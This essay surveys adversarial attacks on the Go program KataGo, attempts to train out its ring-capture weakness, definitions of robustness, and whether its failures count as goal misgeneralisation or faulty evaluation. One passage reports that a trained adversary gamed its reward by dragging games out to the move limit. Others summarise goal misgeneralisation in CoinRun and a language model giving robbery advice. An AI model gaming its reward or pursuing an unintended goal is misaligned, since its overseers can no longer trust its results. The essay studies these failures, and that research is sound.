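A hand-coded input like the one that fixed ladders would be much harder to write for rings. Code can easily count a ring's liberties, but the ring's safety also depends on its eyes, the stones inside it, and whether its owner can capture part of the surrounding wall. No simple routine can evaluate all of these.

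## Have any of the defences worked?

Two projects have tried to train the weakness out of KataGo. From December 2022, Wu added cyclic positions to the program's regular training. Tseng and colleagues took the original target, Latest, and trained it through nine rounds against an adversary that they kept improving. Both programs learned to beat the attacks they had trained on, but both still lost to newly trained adversaries, nearly all of which won by capturing a ring. (Their other defence, replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, failed in the same way.)

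### What would count as robust?

A Go program can be robust without being unbeatable. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards: human robustness, training-compute robustness and inference-compute robustness.

A program is human-robust if it never loses through a blunder that a person would avoid. In the formal definition, an all-knowing observer can pick any moments in a game and have a person of ordinary skill choose the moves there instead of the program. The program fails if this person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

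The observer picks the moments because a person couldn't be expected to know when the program is about to go wrong. The improvement has to be intentional because some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can break up an attack by accident. They lose this protection once they learn not to waste moves. In Go, the simplest meaning of a substantially better result is a win instead of a loss. The definition applies only to a stated set of opponents. Otherwise no program could ever pass, because one could imagine an all-powerful opponent that beats every program but resigns as soon as a person steps in.

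A Go program's training-compute robustness at level p is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against the program, while using no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can calculate this minimum, but every successful attack gives an upper limit. If an adversary wins 75 per cent of its games after 3,671 GPU-days of training, the program's robustness at p = 0.25 is at most 3,671 GPU-days.

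A program's robustness at p = 0.5 also can't exceed the compute used to train it, because a copy of the program would win half the games. If an attacker has the weights, the robustness is zero, because she can copy the program without training anything. Tseng and colleagues therefore also express the compute used for an attack as a share of the compute used to train the victim. They don't say how large a share would be enough.

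Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more deeply. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues let each program play a copy of itself that always used 512 visits. The copy wins half the games when both sides have 512 visits, and fewer as the program gets more visits. If an adversary's win rate falls more slowly than the copy's, the program needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat an equally skilled player.

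### KataGo's own retraining

Adversarial training means training a program on the positions or opponents that beat it. KataGo's version uses positions. In December 2022, KataGo began playing 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic-adversary's strategy. Wu later added other kinds of cyclic position that online Go players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so its training data now include rings that are in real danger.

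The cyclic adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million more training steps, but the adversary eventually lost all 400 games against a retrained network with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against a network from May 2023, and it won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which they estimated had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network. They started with the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days. Over several months they kept replacing its victim with KataGo's newest network, so they named the result the continuous-adversary. It beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and in 27 per cent at 65,536.

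The continuous-adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's retraining left fewer positions to exploit, so the adversary had to specialise. They also trained an adversary that uses a different method, the gift attack, which won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

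In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network lost 3 per cent of its games to the continuous-adversary at 4,096 visits, and none of its 200 games to the gift-adversary at 512 visits. KataGo also learned to resist the continuous-adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 one. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. They call it the big-adversary because it gets KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. In one sample game on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo completes the ring at move 198 and can no longer save it after that move. The adversary captures the ring at move 233.

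| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Training cost as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

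In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues report a higher win rate against the retrained KataGo, saying that further training raised an adversary's rate from 0 to 92 per cent, but they don't give the visit count. At 4,096 visits, none of these adversaries won more than 75 per cent of its games.

The cost column includes all the training behind each adversary, including the earlier versions it grew out of. Someone who already had the May 2023 adversary could have produced the big-adversary for less than 1 per cent of what the May 2024 network cost to train. (Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo's costs somewhat higher than Wang and colleagues did, because they allow for the deeper search in its later training. On their figures, the original cyclic-adversary cost 10 per cent as much as Latest, not 14.)

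The big-adversary also won 35 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the continuous-adversary, which had trained against KataGo networks from the preceding months. So the December network already had the weakness that the big-adversary exploits, but the continuous-adversary's training had settled on a different one.

### How KataGo gives away two stones

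The gift attack relies on superko, the ban on repeating a whole-board position. The adversary has a group that is dead because it has only one eye. KataGo then plays a pointless move that lets the group form a second eye.

The sequence is easiest to follow on three points in a row, numbered 1 to 3, at the edge of the dead group. Suppose KataGo is White and has a stone on point 2, while points 1 and 3 are empty. White's other stones are next to point 3, so White can play there at any time to connect the stone on point 2 and keep the dead group from making an eye.

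1. White plays on point 1. Its two stones now have a single liberty, on point 3.
2. Black plays on point 3 and captures both stones. Black's new stone has a single liberty, on point 2.
3. White would like to play on point 2 and capture that stone. But this would leave a white stone on point 2 and the other two points empty, exactly as before step 1, so superko forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere. Black connects on point 2, point 1 becomes the second eye, and the whole group is alive.

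Go players call steps 1 to 3 "sending two, returning one". Even if the rules allow the recapture, White gains nothing from it, because the board returns to its earlier position. The attack depends on positional superko, which compares only the stones. Step 3 would restore the earlier position with the other player to move, so a version of superko that also considers whose turn it is would allow the recapture. White can sometimes escape by making a threat elsewhere. If Black answers it, the board has changed and the recapture becomes legal. The attacker therefore tries to leave few threats on the board.

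In the first sample game on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first offers the adversary two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and does so repeatedly after that. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, so another such offer there would bring its dead group to life. KataGo makes that offer at move 344. It still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it does the same on the left side and loses by 10.5 points.

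According to KataGo's developer, the gift attack works because the policy head and the value head both misjudge a sequence of just two or three moves, which is why search fixes this problem more easily than it fixes rings. He was replying to a reader of the researchers' summary of the study, *Beyond the Board*, who had suggested that the attack might work because its consequences lie too far ahead for KataGo to see. He found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule does. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises, because the version of superko in force almost never matters and similar shapes occur in ordinary games where the move is harmless.

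KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. But the recapture becomes forbidden only after Black has captured the two stones, so the input can't mark it before the gift. The network would have to predict the ban two moves in advance.

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by training an adversary from an early version of the cyclic-adversary that hadn't yet learned to use rings, to encourage it to explore. During training, it also exploited the setup by using long ko fights to drag games out to the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. The researchers began counting such games as losses, which cut their share from 59 to 22 per cent. When they made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest possible normal defeat, the share fell to zero. After they reported the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift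 positions, so the weakness probably wasn't new.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A developer can write training positions by hand only for attacks that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the process by training victim and adversary in turn, starting with Latest as the victim and the cyclic-adversary as its opponent. In each round they trained the victim against the current adversary until the victim's win rate levelled off, then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

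The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned from both sides' moves in self-play, so only about 10 per cent of its training data came from games against the adversary. The researchers chose this share after preliminary tests. With 20 per cent or more, the victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 5 per cent or less it learned to resist the attack more slowly. KataGo's official training uses a far smaller share because its main aim is strong play.

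| Round | Victim's training, GPU-days | Adversary's training, GPU-days | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training on. With at least 16 visits, it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But the victims rarely reached 100 per cent, even though their opponents were terrible Go players. With only 4 visits, the victims remained vulnerable throughout.

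The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59 per cent of its games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits. It still won 42 per cent at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512. (The paper's introduction gives 90 per cent, presumably for a shallower search.)

Training this adversary, including all earlier rounds, took 26 per cent as much compute as training its victim. The victim's total includes the compute used to train the eight adversaries it trained against. Excluding that, the share would be about a third. The ninth round of attack alone, starting from the eighth adversary, took less than 4 per cent of the victim's total.

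All nine adversaries captured rings, but set them up differently. The first got the victim to make a ring with an eye, around a small living group. The second built a very large inner group. The fourth to sixth marked out their own territory and let the victim invade, which cut off the stones that ended up inside the ring. The seventh and eighth used ko fights in the inner group, and the ninth used a small diamond of stones. Tseng and colleagues think a person who could defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against all of them, but the victims had to learn each variation largely separately.

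The later rounds of the contest were not a strong test of the method. Tseng and colleagues were running short of computing power, and the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight performed poorly against victims with 16 or more visits. The next victim in each case therefore had little to learn from at higher visit counts. The researchers doubt whether defending against such weak adversaries provides a useful training signal. With a larger computing budget, the final victim might have been harder to beat.

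### The atari and stall attacks

The ninth adversary had trained against every earlier victim, which a real attacker couldn't normally do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that had access only to the finished ninth victim.

The first of these is called the atari-adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari. It started from the same early version as the gift-adversary, but it learned to use rings. The victim's ring contains several bamboo joints, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap one point wide. The pairs normally can't be separated, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner connects by playing on the other.

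The adversary surrounds the ring, then threatens to split one of the joints. The victim should capture one of the many stones in atari. Instead it connects the joint, which leaves the ring with only one liberty, and the adversary captures the entire ring on its next move. After using 5 per cent as much computation as the victim, this adversary won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

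The stall-adversary passes on its first few moves, then gets the victim to make a roughly square ring. Tseng and colleagues trained it from the finished cyclic-adversary in 211 GPU-days. It won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. When it plays Black, its opening passes work only because a KataGo setting stops the victim from passing in reply and winning immediately on komi. With the setting off, the attack fails when the adversary plays Black, though the researchers expect that an adversary trained under those conditions would have found another cyclic attack.

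Both adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the victims' 512, but they didn't win by searching more. With only 64 visits, the atari, stall and gift adversaries won between 55 and 91 per cent of their games against their victims. Without any search, they won between 13 and 29 per cent.

The ninth adversary beat the ninth victim in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, so the other adversaries' poor results at that setting don't show that the victim is safe when it searches deeply. They do suggest that such an attack is hard to find from scratch. The original cyclic-adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deeper search. The atari and stall adversaries levelled off, and nobody knows whether more training would have produced a similar jump.

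### How much protection did training provide?

None of the defended programs is human-robust. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could avoid these blunders virtually every time. In the cyclic attacks they illustrate, the amateur only has to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured, which is easy because those stones have few liberties. In the gift attack, the amateur connects instead of offering two stones, and in the atari attack, plays almost anywhere except the point that fills their own liberty. Tseng and colleagues argue this from the positions and did not report trials with amateurs, but the required moves are simple.

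By the inference-compute standard, the defences' success depends on the attack. The defended programs overcome the gift, atari and stall attacks fairly efficiently when they search more. But each program needs more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat a copy of itself.

The compute used for training gives more reason for optimism. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim needed only 8 GPU-days to learn to resist an attack that had taken 273 to develop. KataGo's official training also dealt with the continuous and gift attacks within months.

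New attacks also take more compute to train and win less often. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days and won 97 per cent of its games against Latest at 4,096 visits. The big-adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, including its earlier versions, and won 75 per cent against the May 2024 network at the same setting. This comparison isn't exact, because the newer network is also a stronger player overall. An attacker who builds on an existing adversary needs compute only for the additional training.

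Some evidence suggests that defence against one cyclic attack helps against others. In the nine-round contest, successive victims resisted the continuous-adversary better up to the fourth, though none had trained against it. Later victims did not improve further, perhaps partly because the adversaries they trained against had become weaker. The continuous-adversary won only 5 per cent of its games against the ninth victim. But the ninth adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, in 66 per cent of games at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096.

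Nine rounds of direct attack may have protected the program more broadly than KataGo's hand-written positions did, but they also made it slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the ninth victim's estimated rating is 5017, about 107 points below Latest but still far above any human.

Whether a developer could eventually train against every attack depends mostly on how many kinds of cyclic attack there are and how well a defence against one works against the rest. Tseng and colleagues think a full defence is possible if the program trains on a large enough collection of attacks. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer gives a reason to doubt this, which is that rings can occur in an enormous number of situations. They can differ in size, in whether they have a large eye, a small one or none, and in how many liberties every nearby group has. The stones inside may be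 alive, dead or unsettled, there may be ko fights, and a ring can contain another ring. An adversary finds one or two weaknesses more or less by chance and then specialises in them, without discovering the others.

That fits the results. Each adversary used a recognisable variation, and the big-adversary exploited a weakness in the December network that the continuous-adversary had missed. But ordinary capturing races also vary enormously, and KataGo learns to handle most of them through self-play, so the number of variations alone doesn't make the defence impossible. According to the developer, lessons from ordinary races seem to carry over poorly to rings, and rings are too rare in self-play to make up for it.

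### Untested proposals

Finding new attacks took up nearly all the computation in the nine-round contest, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for more efficient ways to find them. One option is latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the network's internal activations instead of complete games that lead to a mistake. A more efficient search would let the victim train against many more attacks. It would also help if the victim learned more from each attack, but existing methods for training Go programs evidently don't achieve this.

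Other proposals would replace ordinary self-play with methods such as policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which maintains a population of strategies and repeatedly trains new ones against mixtures of the old. Some of these might learn to use rings without being shown them, and the rest of the population would then have to learn to defend. But the nine-round contest resembles a small version of this, and training its adversaries took a lot of compute, so a larger population could easily have the same problem.

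Counterfactual regret minimisation comes from poker, where programs that use it have beaten professional players. For each decision, the program records how much better it would have done with each alternative (the "regret") and gradually shifts towards the alternatives with the most regret. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a different method to approximate an equilibrium. Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, which suggests that size alone doesn't rule out such methods. But Stratego and poker both involve hidden information, unlike Go, and it isn't clear whether a program trained this way would play Go as well as KataGo.

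Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the victim change while the attacker is learning its weaknesses. All the attacks so far rely on a frozen victim that makes the same kind of mistake game after game. A program that updated itself after losses could make an attack outdated before the attacker had finished training. But developers would no longer have a fixed model to test, and someone like Pelrine, who prepares against one program and then attacks another, might still win a few games before the program adapted.

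### KataGo today

In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, which he credits to examples added to its training. But he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable in such positions. He expects that some combination of a large enough ring, liberties, eyes and ko fights will still fool KataGo, however many examples he adds.

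KataGo's training has continued on a larger scale. According to its training site, in April 2026 the project began using a new, very large network for self-play, which an outside contributor had trained with the company ZhiziGo. By mid-2026 the newest regular network had trained on about 5.9 billion positions, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network that the big-adversary beat. The site's update log lists new networks and software but no further work on cyclic attacks. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they don't show whether the newer networks are more robust.

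KataGo has also begun to use transformers. *Transformers are here*, an undated note from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that a new transformer network plays significantly better at the same number of playouts and misreads complicated fights less often. Tseng and colleagues had found transformers weaker than convolutional networks at Go, which may no longer be true. The note does not mention rings.

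The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and it wasn't the strongest available at the time. KataGo had started releasing a larger type of network that month, but they left it out because supporting it would have taken extra engineering work. Their results therefore don't show how well the 2026 networks would resist an adversary trained specifically against them.

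## Did KataGo learn the wrong goal or a faulty model of the game?

A program can lose a won game because training gave it a goal other than winning or because it misjudges the position, and the two faults need different repairs. If KataGo had learned the wrong goal, its developers would have to show it the right one. If it misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones, they have to teach it to judge them correctly, which has turned out to be hard.

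### Four ways to fail

A misspecified objective is a reward that doesn't match what the designers want, so a system can score well while doing badly by their real standards. Tseng and colleagues had this problem when their gift-adversary learned to drag games out to the move limit, and they had to change the reward.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is exactly right. The system learns to pursue a different goal that earned the same reward in training, and it keeps pursuing that goal competently in situations where the two goals require different behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns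 a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program mostly ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, getting past the obstacles as capably as before.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeats the experiment, indicates how little the coin mattered. The trained program picked it up in 59 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline program. Even that small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

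A system with a faulty evaluation pursues the right goal but misjudges certain kinds of situations, while remaining competent in others. For example, a Go program that misreads a ladder keeps adding stones to a doomed chain because it predicts that the chain will escape.

Finally, a system may lack skill. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a program that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world, and has learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it lacked the skill to cope and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed this partner around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though its inputs included its past rewards. That is goal misgeneralisation,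 because the program could still navigate but used the skill to follow its partner instead of to score.

Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues treat faulty evaluation as a separate category. They divide failures into those of goals and those of capability, and would count a misread ladder as a capability failure, along with the program stuck at the top of the map. For KataGo, it helps to distinguish faulty evaluation from a general lack of skill, because the program outplays professionals everywhere except around rings.

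The transformer and the convolutional program trained alongside it became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. That is the opposite of what we would expect if misjudging rings were an ordinary mistake, since Wang and colleagues suggest that fixing KataGo's ordinary mistakes may be mostly a matter of building a stronger player.

### What the formal definitions say about KataGo

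Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of a sequence of actions, τ. Perhaps an agent produced it while trying to maximise some reward R, or perhaps a "device" produced it by following a fixed rule d with no goal at all. Each explanation gives the sequence a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

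Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. A program has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new situation and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. The researchers tested this on simulated paths in a small grid world. For a path that led to the goal's old location, the calculated probability that an agent had produced it was 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for a path that went wrong because the program had only memorised a route and the starting point had moved.

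Read literally, this definition probably covers KataGo too, because KataGo's play is plainly purposeful and its reward is low when it loses to the adversary. But a player with the right goal and a mistaken view of the board also looks purposeful, and the formula has no term for mistaken views.

Shah and colleagues' stricter definition requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, but behave in a way that fits some other goal instead. Behaviour fits a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They count a system as capable of a task if it could become good at it with little further training compared with learning it from scratch.

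Whether KataGo meets that condition depends on how broadly one defines the task. In the nine-round contest between attack and defence, the victim never needed more than 85 GPU-days to learn to resist the current adversary, compared with at least 15,881 for its original training. So it was capable of beating any particular attack. But the next adversary always found a ring that the victim misjudged, and nobody has yet trained a program to judge all rings correctly. If the task is to handle rings in general, KataGo fails the condition and its losses count as a failure of capability.

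CoinRun was much easier to fix than KataGo. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The program could already move around a level and only had to learn what to aim for. In the nine-round contest, about 10 per cent of the training data came from games against an adversary, yet new rings still beat the final victim. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody trained an opponent to hide coins where the CoinRun program would miss them. Still, the difference is what one would expect if KataGo is misjudging positions rather than pursuing the wrong goal.

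### The ring as a false belief

KataGo's training objective was exact. A simulator determined who had won each game, under rules that the network received as inputs, and a program that loses a ring of stones and the game gets no credit. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward while doing something its designers didn't intend. KataGo, by contrast, does badly on its training objective when it loses this way.

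Few systems have such a clear record. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. This could be goal misgeneralisation, if the model learned to be informative from harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred such advice, in which case the reward itself was at fault.

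KataGo's reward for winning was correct, and changing it wouldn't have brought any dangerous rings into the training games. One could fairly call the objective too narrow in its choice of opponents, because training rewarded KataGo for beating copies of itself and its users want a program that beats everyone.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a program's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to its understanding of the reward. KataGo doesn't have to learn either, because its simulator applies the rules exactly. So if KataGo has a faulty "world model", the fault can only be in the network's estimates of which moves are promising and who will win.

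KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning resemble false beliefs. They usually stay above 99 per cent until just before it loses the ring, and with a much deeper search it often finds the move that would save it. The CoinRun program, by contrast, ran past a coin in plain view.

KataGo's confident estimate could also be wrong because the value head learned to predict the results of self-play. Its figure of 99 per cent might be roughly accurate for a game in which KataGo also plays the attacker and overlooks the capture, but not for a game against an opponent that makes the capture. Researchers could test this by having KataGo play both sides from positions where the ring is already lost. If the ring's owner usually won, the estimate would be accurate for self-play.

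The cause resembles goal misgeneralisation in one respect. Langosco and colleagues trained another program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. If Wu's explanation is right, KataGo faced a similar ambiguity between the true liberty count and a running sum that goes wrong only in large loops. Wu calls the result misgeneralisation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, but on his explanation KataGo misgeneralised a concept for judging positions rather than a goal.

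The essay's author had been certain that a strong Go program would properly learn a concept as basic as a liberty. He took KataGo's failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. One commenter agreed, since KataGo had apparently learned a concept very close to the real one but distinct from it. Wu replied that the true count and the running sum may both be simple concepts, so a program could learn either.

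### When does a wrong estimate amount to a wrong goal?

A serious objection to calling this a false belief is that KataGo's search rarely reaches the end of a game. Until it does, the actual result has no influence on the choice of move, and the search looks for positions that the network rates highly. On this view, the program's goal is to maximise the network's rating, so an error in the rating is an error in the goal.

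Suppose, with invented numbers, that completing a ring leaves KataGo with a 3 per cent chance of winning, but its network estimates 99 per cent. A safe move elsewhere leaves it with a 95 per cent chance, which the network estimates correctly. KataGo completes the ring. A program that judged both positions perfectly would make the same move if it valued having a ring on the board as much as an extra 96 percentage points of winning chance.

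In general, let v(s) be the true chance of winning from position s, and let the network's estimate be

v̂(s) = v(s) + e(s)

A program's estimate of a position's value, v̂, equals the true value v plus some difference e. A program that picks the move with the highest v̂ therefore makes the same choices as one that knows v perfectly and wants to maximise v + e. We can describe e as an error or as a preference for rings of stones, and the moves in a single game fit both descriptions.

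More search should reduce an error in KataGo's model of the game, because it brings the program closer to the real outcome, but it should leave a wrong goal unchanged. KataGo plays better moves at higher visit counts, which favours the faulty model, though less clearly than it may seem. A program whose goal was simply to keep its rings would also rescue one once its search had found the threat, and its estimate would also collapse when it lost one. Pelrine's one loss to the KGS bot is slight evidence against such a goal, because the bot won despite losing its ring.

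A proper test would use positions where KataGo must choose between keeping the ring and winning the game, for example where it can give up the ring and win by half a point or save it and lose. The positions should be close enough to the end for the search to play out both lines. With enough search, the complete program would have to choose the win because its simulator scores finished games exactly, so in the limit the code determines its goal. The network without search could choose either.

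Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on CoinRun. Their program had two learned parts, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic was also wrong. Across 950 images, it gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor might just be following these mistaken estimates, the researchers let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an actor following it should have stopped there or turned back. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. It had evidently acquired a tendency to go right that the critic's mistake could not explain.

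The policy head and value head play roughly those roles in KataGo, so a similar experiment could separate their effects. Researchers could take ring positions whose correct result an expert has worked out, replace the value head's estimates with the true values and leave the policy head alone. If KataGo then saved the ring after a modest search, the mistaken value estimate must have caused the loss. If it still played elsewhere, the policy head would have a problem of its own. The search is slow to try any move the policy head gives a very low probability, so a fair test would compare the ring-saving move with equally unlikely moves in ordinary positions.

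"False belief" seems to me a better description of the complete program than "wrong goal", which would apply equally to every game program that has to estimate positions it can't search to the end. But the objection is right about KataGo's behaviour in practice. In the five hardest positions, it didn't find the right move even with a billion visits, so the correction guaranteed in theory may never happen.

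The gift attack fits the same description, since a deeper search usually corrects the mistake. The network receives the superko rule as an input but hasn't learned to use it.

### Why the pass attack is harder to classify

The pass-adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, the scattered stones keep KataGo from scoring much of its territory, and the adversary wins. Human players would remove those stones as dead, but the researchers had switched off KataGo's settings for human-style play. KataGo lost under rules that were part of its training.

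KataGo's training varied the scoring method, the ko rule and several other details from game to game. Wu estimated that games under the exact rules of the match made up a few per cent of the training data, or 10 to 20 per cent counting rule sets that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter here. No other set of rules was more common.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games that KataGo played without search against this adversary. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's network predicted the final score to within about two points, so neural networks can learn to judge these positions.

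When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, it won all 1,600 games against the same adversary. This makes its losses look less like another result of a faulty model of the game. KataGo was winning as long as it kept playing, and its only mistake was to pass.

This makes goal misgeneralisation more plausible than it is for rings. Goal misgeneralisation requires that KataGo be capable of winning, which it was here but in general isn't with rings. Its behaviour also fits another goal quite well: ending the game once it is ahead by the way people count. In games between two copies of KataGo, doing that may nearly always have coincided with winning. A misspecified objective is a worse fit. A system with one normally follows the letter of its instructions while violating their spirit, whereas KataGo lost under the literal rules in games it would have won by the way people count.

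On the other hand, the value head predicted a large win under the rules it had received. If the program had knowingly pursued a different kind of victory, that estimate should have been low. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions were very unlike those in self-play. It would help to change the rule inputs and see whether the predicted score and the probability of passing also change. If they don't, the network is not using the scoring rule, much as it doesn't account for superko in the gift attack, and "faulty evaluation" would describe both failures.

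The adversary could no longer exploit KataGo once KataGo searched with at least 32 visits per move. This doesn't show whether KataGo had learned the wrong goal or a faulty model of the game, because the search scores two consecutive passes with hand-written code and so would override a learned habit of passing in either case.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* takes one side of another dispute, arguing that the era of computer dominance in Go, usually dated to 2016, hadn't really begun. Its reasons are that KataGo is the strongest program people can play against, strong human players can beat it with a method they can learn, and other leading programs seem to have the same weakness.

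An earlier version of the post said that Go had been "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play, which has never happened in Go, and the author changed the title. Another commenter thought that the weakness was specific to KataGo and was little evidence about Go programs in general. He withdrew this after the researchers described their results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

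A more substantial objection was that people hadn't found the method themselves. The method came from a training run that used 7 to 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own. The author compared this to preparing for a chess match. If he studied Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer and it found a refutation of one of Carlsen's openings, he would still be the one who won the game. The critic replied that it would be a borderline case if the author could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times. The author answered that no one can memorise millions of games, so the player still has to learn a general idea and apply it at the board. He also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit.

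I think the author is right about who won Pelrine's games. That doesn't settle whether KataGo is superhuman, because the two sides meant different things by the word. Another commenter described it more accurately as "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

A program's average strength depends on whom it plays. If w(q) is its expected score against opponent q, and μ(q) is the share of its games that it plays against q, then

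average-case performance = Σ μ(q) w(q)

worst-case performance = the lowest w(q) among the opponents allowed

A program's average win rate can look excellent until an attack against it becomes popular. Suppose a program wins 99.9 per cent of its games against ordinary opponents and 3 per cent against anyone who knows the attack. If one opponent in a thousand knows it, the program wins 99.8 per cent of its games overall. If one in ten does, it wins about 90 per cent. The worst-case win rate is 3 per cent in both cases.

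| Claim about KataGo | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| It plays ordinary Go better than any human | Estimated rating of 4500 at 512 visits; best human 3845 | Yes, if ratings can be compared across programs |
| It beats people who don't know its weakness | No known use of these attacks between its release in 2019 and the researchers' work | Yes |
| It beats strong players who have studied its weakness | Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KGS bot; later needed three attempts at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network | No for the older networks; unclear for retrained ones |
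| No weak player can beat it reliably | The cyclic-adversary won 97% of games; a later one won 75% against the May 2024 network | No |

The evidence about unprepared people is stronger than it may look, because anyone on a public server can play the same unchanging bot repeatedly and adjust to it. Wang and colleagues point out that people are in a sense already attacking the bots this way, but the researchers knew of nobody who had turned the weakness into a winning method.

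The essay's title is therefore too broad if "superhuman" refers to average strength, but justified for the programs of early 2023 if the word means that no prepared human can win. Wang and colleagues use the first sense, so they can call the programs superhuman in a title that says adversarial policies beat them.

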